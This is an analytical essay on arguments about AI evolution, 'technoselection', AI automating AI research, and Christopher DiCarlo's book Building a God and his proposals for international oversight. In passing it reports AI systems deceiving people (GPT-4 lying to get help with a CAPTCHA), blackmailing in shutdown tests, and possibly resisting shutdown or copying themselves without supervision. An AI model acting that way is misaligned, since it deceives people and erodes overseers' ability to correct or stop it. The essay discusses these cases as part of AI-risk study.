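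Boudry and Friederich accept that AI can meet the conditions but reject the conclusion. Blind selection tends to produce selfishness, but breeders can select against it. Many dogs are meek because people killed the aggressive ones or stopped them from breeding. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if humans control its reproduction. AI is also domesticated by that test, because people decide which systems to develop and release.

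Competition need not change this. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers want safety and regulators demand it. Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated AI can be dangerous, since an army could develop a lethal system on purpose. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI would be a grave danger if it "went feral", meaning that AI systems copied themselves and competed without human supervision.

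Most of this criticism doesn't apply to *Machine Evolution*. Bullock and colleagues list Hendrycks's paper among the works they drew on, but they never argue that evolution will make machines selfish. They also emphasise the distinction between natural and artificial selection, which Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of neglecting. The criticism does apply to one passage, where Bullock and colleagues ask what might follow if the basic aims of machine learning were "survival and optimal functionality". Artificial selection gives machines a drive to survive only if people select for it, knowingly or not. Instrumental convergence is a reason to expect such a drive that doesn't depend on evolution.

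Technoselection is harder to fit into Boudry and Friederich's argument, because their reassurance depends largely on humans doing the selecting. They consider AI that improves itself, and reply that it would plan its own evolution, so the selection still wouldn't be blind. They may well be right, but a planned process doesn't have to serve human interests. Dogs are docile because breeders selected for docility, and nobody knows which traits an AI would select for in its successors.

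Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see a problem even while humans remain in charge. They argue that selecting cows for traits such as milk yield doesn't affect farmers' ability to control them, but selecting AI for intelligence might affect developers' ability to control it. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people have selected chess programs for skill for decades without making them harder to control.

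But chess programs are a poor test. Boudry and Friederich themselves note that a chess program has no conception of what it is or how it affects the world, and they report that many people expect developers to build AI that has one.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add in *Reply to Boudry* that people can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour, and that behavioural tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Breeders can't remove a trait they never see, so this is a more serious problem for artificial selection than selfishness is.

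### Is technoselection near?

Bullock and colleagues predicted that technoselection was "likely near". This prediction is easier to judge if producing new designs is treated separately from choosing between them.

AI now does much of the production. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Boris Cherny, an engineer at Anthropic, had shipped 22 code changes in a day, each written entirely by Claude. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) writes in *Import AI 455* that the vast majority of people he meets at leading labs now code entirely through AI. They also increasingly use it to write tests and check the code, so AI has begun to make some of the smaller choices too.

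People still make most of the larger ones. In one experiment, Anthropic asked AI agents to work out how a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. In roughly a week, two human researchers had closed about 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable result. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but humans chose the problem and the scoring system. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Anthropic says Claude still falls well short of people at choosing goals.

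AI has done worse at inventing new training methods. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked models to match the gains from a recent human technique they had never seen. In that technique, an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. The best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, even though the experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. This is an early result from a single technique, but AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies. Agents make progress when success is easy to verify, and struggle when it isn't.

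These limits may not last long. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that the abilities needed for AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to test.

Technoselection has already arrived if it only requires machines to help shape their successors, but not if machines must decide which designs survive, although their share of those decisions is growing. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system in which coding agents rewrite themselves, selects agents that do well on tests chosen by humans, as Boudry points out. Bullock and colleagues recommend "keeping humans in the loop". Judging by this example, that could mean people continue to set the tests and decide which systems to release.

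### What the magazine version adds

The forum version ends with human control of machines slipping away "one generation of intelligent computing machines at a time". In *Humanist Perspectives*, Bullock and colleagues keep that line but add that the trend need not continue. They call for guardrails, demonstrably safe AI, and institutions and regulations to enforce global coordination. They don't say what the guardrails should be or who would enforce the coordination, and the comparison with biology can't settle either question.

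The magazine version also has a new opening about how Darwin's theory removed the need for a god to explain the origin of species. In a new passage later on, Bullock and colleagues suggest that humans may be making gods of their own. They predict that AGI will foresee future conditions far better than any person and redesign the next generation of machines to suit those conditions. Eventually the machines might regard humanity as a "quaint historical remnant". "In building such gods", they write, people can only hope to learn how to limit, control or contain them. The wording is close to the title of DiCarlo's book. The passage is much more confident than the forum version, but Bullock and colleagues offer no new evidence for its claims.

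They also call technoselection Lamarckian because of this foresight, which stretches the term. Lamarck's theory was about passing on what earlier generations had acquired, not planning for future conditions.

The passage ends with a remark by I. J. Good, a British mathematician who worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park. Good said that the first ultra-intelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Bullock and colleagues present such a machine as the kind of god we should want. But if a machine were docile enough to give honest advice about controlling it, much of the control problem would already be solved. People would have to select for docility before what the paper calls technoselection took over, while they still had the power to choose.

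## Building a God and DiCarlo's public advocacy

In *Building a God*, DiCarlo tries to persuade general readers that people should work out how to control superintelligence before anyone builds it. Prometheus published the 352-page book in January 2025. DiCarlo had outlined it in a 2024 interview with the writer Scott Douglas Jacobsen. Three chapters cover the history, benefits and harms of AI, and another three cover what readers can do, starting with a chapter on critical thinking and ethics.

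DiCarlo argues that someone will probably build superintelligence, that companies and countries are racing to do so without adequate oversight, and that the machine might not keep to the ethics people give it. He concludes that public pressure and international oversight have to come first.

### The argument

DiCarlo told Jacobsen that ChatGPT had shortened his estimate of when very powerful AI would arrive from at least 40 years to about four. He points to games that people once thought machines would never master, such as chess, *Jeopardy!* and Go. He also describes three camps on how AGI might arrive. One expects it to come from more computing power and data, another thinks AI needs a body to learn about the physical world, and the third expects many systems to share whatever any one of them learns. DiCarlo doesn't choose between them, but he expects people to let AGI improve itself whichever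 camp is right. On The Second City's podcast in May 2025, he said "we have no idea what's going to happen at that point".

DiCarlo often says that nobody knows what will happen, yet he treats the arrival of AGI as a question of when. Both claims can hold only if at least one of the routes to AGI works. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligence or whether it is possible. He thinks larger language models won't be nearly enough, and calls recursive self-improvement a "rhetorical crutch" for discussing science fiction. His dismissal of self-improvement is hard to accept now that AI writes most of Anthropic's code and runs some of its experiments. It is still unclear how far self-improvement can go, and DiCarlo's list of games in which AI has beaten humans doesn't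 settle the question.

DiCarlo told Jacobsen that each company in the AI race believes it can control what it builds, like a showman with King Kong in chains. Fear of China adds to the pressure. Governments already had AI policies in 2024, but he said these dealt mostly with bias, misinformation and lost jobs.

DiCarlo wrote about the AI race again in *Artificial Intelligence and Humanism in Action*, an essay published in Humanist Perspectives around late 2025. It is much angrier about the billionaires who run AI companies, though some of the sarcasm may not be his. He says in a note that he had Claude rewrite that part in a mix of his own style and those of Carl Sagan and Christopher Hitchens. The essay repeats Sam Harris's claim that the first to reach AGI would be at least 500,000 years ahead of the competition. At the Santa Barbara talk, Bernstein wrote down 50 years. Neither number is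 a measurement, but companies will race if they believe the lead would be decisive.

DiCarlo also told the Santa Barbara audience that money and power were in charge. That is probably too simple. Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, noted on the podcast Clearer Thinking that many of the industry's leaders wrote about the benefits of such AI long before they were billionaires. If they were sincere, they would have a reason to continue even without the profits, which makes the race harder to stop.

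The next step is that AI might disobey what the book calls "its humanly programmed ethical behavior commands". DiCarlo says an AI could also follow an instruction too literally. He told Jacobsen about an episode of the cartoon *Rick and Morty* in which Rick orders his spaceship to keep Summer safe. The ship kills a man who bangs on it, and when Summer objects, it paralyses the next one instead. In a similar example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI ordered to make paperclips runs out of metal and starts using people.

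Alternatively, the AI could become conscious and refuse to let people switch it off. DiCarlo doesn't explain how this would happen, but his argument doesn't depend on the AI being conscious, because instrumental convergence could lead a machine with no awareness to resist shutdown.

DiCarlo's later essay is better on this point. It lists cases in which existing systems deceived people, including GPT-4 lying to a worker to get help with a CAPTCHA, and models using blackmail in tests that threatened them with shutdown. He adds that none of these systems is conscious. Researchers design such tests to see what a model will do under pressure, so the results show that this behaviour is possible, but not how common it would be in ordinary use.

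DiCarlo hopes for three lines of defence: alignment with human values, a "box" that the AI can't leave, and a way to contain it if it gets out. Nobody knows whether any of them will work. He told Jacobsen that estimates of the chance of AI harming humanity ranged from 5 to 20 per cent, and that even 5 per cent would justify a serious effort, since there would be no second chance.

It is a sensible argument for caution, but it doesn't show that oversight is enough. If nobody can control a superintelligence and one failure is final, a ban looks safer, as Eliezer Yudkowsky concludes. DiCarlo looks for a position between Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen, who in DiCarlo's account sees nothing to worry about. DiCarlo signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, but he also wants its benefits, especially in medicine. One compromise he considers is building powerful systems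 that each do a single job, such as planning a trip. He calls these "AGI angels" and mentions the worry that somebody will eventually combine them into a god.

### The comparison with atomic energy

DiCarlo says he drafted an accord in the 1990s for the UN or an independent organisation. It would have required everyone working on very powerful computing to register what they were doing and where, and to be open about their work. A central body could have punished anyone who went "too far too fast". He now compares this body to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons.

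The IAEA has no authority over the arsenals of the nuclear powers, although the publisher's description of the book says it regulates nuclear weapons as well as nuclear energy, and DiCarlo's essay makes a similar comparison. The agency also can't punish violators. It can only report them to the UN Security Council, where the US and China each have a veto. An agency that could "pull the plug" on an American or Chinese project, as DiCarlo wants, would need far more power than the IAEA has.

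DiCarlo has said little in interviews about what the inspectors would look at. His most concrete suggestion is that governments might be able to track chips as they track uranium and plutonium. The best chips are Nvidia's, which come from Taiwan. He also mentions floating-point operations per second, a measure of computing power. With both, an inspector could estimate a site's capacity and check it against what the owner had declared. The comparison with nuclear material works fairly well, because few companies can make the key ingredient and the largest sites, such as the 875-acre Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, are hard to hide.

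The comparison with nuclear inspection is weaker once inspectors are inside a facility. A laboratory can measure a uranium sample's enrichment to see how close it is to weapons grade, but counting chips doesn't show what they are being used for. Katzke and Futerman's plan for checking on rivals has the same weak point. Anyone who steals a finished model can also copy it, which is impossible with a kilogram of uranium. DiCarlo conceded to Jacobsen that there may be ways around chip controls.

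The proposal also varies between interviews. Mitch Joel, host of the podcast *Six Pixels of Separation*, summarised it as an AI version of the Geneva Conventions, or an IAEA "for algorithms". The Geneva Conventions are rules of conduct in war and have no inspectorate like the IAEA's. An algorithm is even harder to track than a chip, because a researcher can memorise one and take it to a new employer.

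According to the podcast Keen On America, DiCarlo thinks AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons because it could destroy humanity without any human taking part. This is another problem for the comparison, because mutually assured destruction, which he credits with restraining the nuclear powers, relies on governments fearing retaliation. It might deter a government from building a superintelligence, but there is no reason to think it would deter the superintelligence.

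### Where such proposals stand in late 2026

Governments have not created an agency of this kind, but the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for a looser international agreement. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), his office said he wanted nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

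The disclosure and the checks resemble parts of DiCarlo's accord, but the list doesn't include a body with the power to punish. The G20 has the advantage of including both the US and China, but it works by consensus and its declarations aren't binding. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, December 2026). Britain could therefore end up asking other countries to accept checks that it hasn't yet written into its own law.

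Some of the competitors have also called for a slowdown. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the leading labs to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly backed the call, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed it more cautiously, and the White House pushed back. Goertzel doubts that the slowdown was ever likely to happen.

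DiCarlo writes in his essay that every company is unwilling to slow down because it fears its rivals. Amodei's call suggests that some might slow down if their rivals did too, which fits the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe in *The Manhattan Trap*. This makes an agreement look more achievable than DiCarlo implies, but it also shows why someone would have to check that every company was complying.

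### Reception

Publishers Weekly gave the book a poor review. The reviewer called it "scattered", disliked the long quotations on nearly every page, and complained that DiCarlo almost completely lost sight of AI in a chapter on basic ethics and critical thinking.

DiCarlo included that chapter deliberately. He told Jacobsen that he wanted readers to be able to construct an argument, notice biases (including their own) and consider the context, and then ground their opinion of AI in an ethical theory such as utilitarianism. The chapter is what one would expect from a teacher of critical thinking, and it gives readers the means to disagree with him. Still, someone who bought the book to read about the "race to control" AI mentioned in its subtitle could reasonably be disappointed by a section on Thomas Hobbes.

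The reviewer also found it hyperbolic to claim that controlling AI matters more than fighting climate change, nuclear annihilation and world hunger. DiCarlo has stood by the claim, telling the Santa Barbara audience that AI was a more important issue than nuclear weapons or the climate. He could argue that a well-controlled superintelligence would help solve the other problems. But his case for oversight requires only that AI pose a serious risk, and sceptics can easily attack the ranking.

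The reviewer was right that DiCarlo leaves the means of achieving consciousness "unspecified", but this does little to weaken his argument, which does not depend on consciousness.

The most damaging criticism is that the book offers no better alternative to programming "human values" into AI. The reviewer accepted DiCarlo's objections that people disagree about which values count and about what it means to act on them.

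DiCarlo's institutional proposals answer part of this. A UN charter, one of the options in the publisher's description, would let governments decide which values count instead of leaving the choice to companies, but engineers would still need a way to make a machine keep to those values. Inspectors could keep a system switched off until its developers had shown that it was safe, which would allow more time to solve that problem. But the inspectors would need a reliable way to tell whether the system's values were good, and nobody has one.

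DiCarlo suggested a version of the golden rule to Jacobsen, in which the machine shouldn't harm others because it wouldn't want to harm itself. This assumes that the machine cares what happens to it and is fair-minded enough to extend the same concern to people. Designers who knew how to make a machine fair-minded would already have solved most of the problem of making it behave ethically.

Anthropic has taken a different approach with Claude. In a passage of Claude's constitution quoted by the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre at DePauw University, the company says that by "good values" it means genuine care and the practical wisdom to apply it, not a fixed set of correct values. This avoids the need for a complete list of values, but a private company still decides what counts as wise. In its article, the Institute also asks how the moral reasons Claude gives relate to the way it actually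 reaches a decision.

### Talks, interviews and courses

DiCarlo has made the same case to many audiences. Guests on *All Thinks Considered*, which ran for 23 episodes in 2024, included the philosopher Peter Singer, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI safety researcher Steve Omohundro. He told Jacobsen that the second season was all about AI, and that he and his colleagues hoped to recruit Keanu Reeves as a spokesman for AI safety. Besides the two courses with Toronto Metropolitan University, he has given numerous public lectures on "AI and the Future of Humanity", according to Convergence Analysis.

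Convergence also planned a book tour of major US and Canadian cities from May 2025, with speeches, interviews and town hall discussions that it would film for the podcast and social media. It is unclear how much of the tour took place. DiCarlo did give interviews that spring, including one for *Ask the ethicist* (2025), an episode of *On Point* from the Boston radio station WBUR.

According to Bernstein's report of the Santa Barbara talk, DiCarlo spoke for about 90 minutes and covered ten benefits and ten harms of AI. He described a phone call in what sounded like his son's voice, saying there had been a traffic accident. He grew suspicious and asked for his son's middle name. He now recommends that families agree on a safe word. He also warned of job losses, said there had better be a plan such as a universal basic income, and advised a parent to steer a child towards nursing or a trade.

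He said our best hope against existential risk was a disaster that humanity survived and treated as a warning. He called for an international governing body and cooperation with China. He advised the audience to read about AI, talk to friends and politicians, vote strategically and boycott social media platforms they disliked. These steps are small compared with the danger he describes, and it is hard to see how boycotting a social network would slow the race to AGI.

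In the 2025 conversation with Euchner in *Research-Technology Management*, a journal for people who run industrial research, DiCarlo put more responsibility on the people who build AI. The two discussed the need for global governance, ethical training and public awareness, and urged technologists to bring moral reasoning into developing AI. This emphasis suits the audience but is in tension with his account of the AI race. If competition forces companies to hurry, a scrupulous engineer may only lose ground to a less scrupulous one, unless rules apply to both.

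DiCarlo's main position has hardly changed since the book. His largest change of mind, about how soon AGI would arrive, came before the book. In the later essay he relies less on machine consciousness and more on what AI systems have already done. He also directs readers towards Canadian politics, including the country's AI minister, Evan Solomon. He still wants treaties like those on nuclear weapons, but he says that, judging by history, they probably won't come, because the powerful rarely restrain themselves voluntarily.

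### What the audience figures can show

For 2024, Convergence reported 184,000 TikTok views, 200-odd newsletter subscriptions and $40,000 of book publicity. These figures measure attention and spending. Convergence in one place calls the views 184,000 "viewers", but one person can account for many views, and a view may last only a few seconds. The book didn't go on sale until January 2025, so the 2024 views are also very little evidence of what the publicity money achieved.

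Convergence does not report surveying people before and after they encountered the work, which it would have to do to show that the work changed their opinions. Ideally, it would also compare them with people who had never come across it. It also does not report that any official or politician acted differently because of the book or the podcast, which it would need to show an effect on policy. Its claims of influence on regulation all concern research reports. Convergence does say that its awareness work "confirmed" that the public is curious about AI but poorly informed, but view counts don't measure how much viewers know, though they may be a sign of curiosity.

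One comment under Bernstein's article is a small piece of evidence of whether DiCarlo's advocacy persuades people. The reader called the article a good survey of the concerns about AI and agreed that there were serious dangers, but considered the talk of threats to human survival closer to fear-mongering. The reader had understood DiCarlo's message but rejected its central point, which a count of views would not show.

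### The book and Convergence's research

DiCarlo's public case agrees with his colleagues' research on the main points, but the research is usually more specific:

| Subject | DiCarlo's public case | Convergence's research |
|---|---|---|
| The race | It is dangerous because nobody will slow down. | *The Manhattan Trap* states the assumptions under which a race could lead to war or loss of control. |
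| Registration | Developers should declare what they are doing and where. | The report on model registries recommends how to design, introduce and enforce them. |
| Chips | Governments might be able to track them like uranium. | The report on chip registration covers registration by manufacturers, traceability and security built into hardware. |
| A global body | It should resemble the IAEA and be able to punish. | Bullock's Global AGI Agency would control the only AGI, and Bullock lists ten difficulties with the idea. |

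DiCarlo's global agency, like the IAEA, would inspect projects that others run, whereas Bullock's would be in charge of the AGI itself. DiCarlo's version concentrates less power, but it lets the race continue and relies on inspectors to catch anyone who breaks the rules.

DiCarlo told Jacobsen that a team at Convergence was working on scenarios, but his own recommendation stays the same in all of them. Timing matters greatly for an international agency. The IAEA opened in 1957, twelve years after the first atomic bombs, while the AGI forecasts DiCarlo quoted in 2024 ranged from two to ten years.
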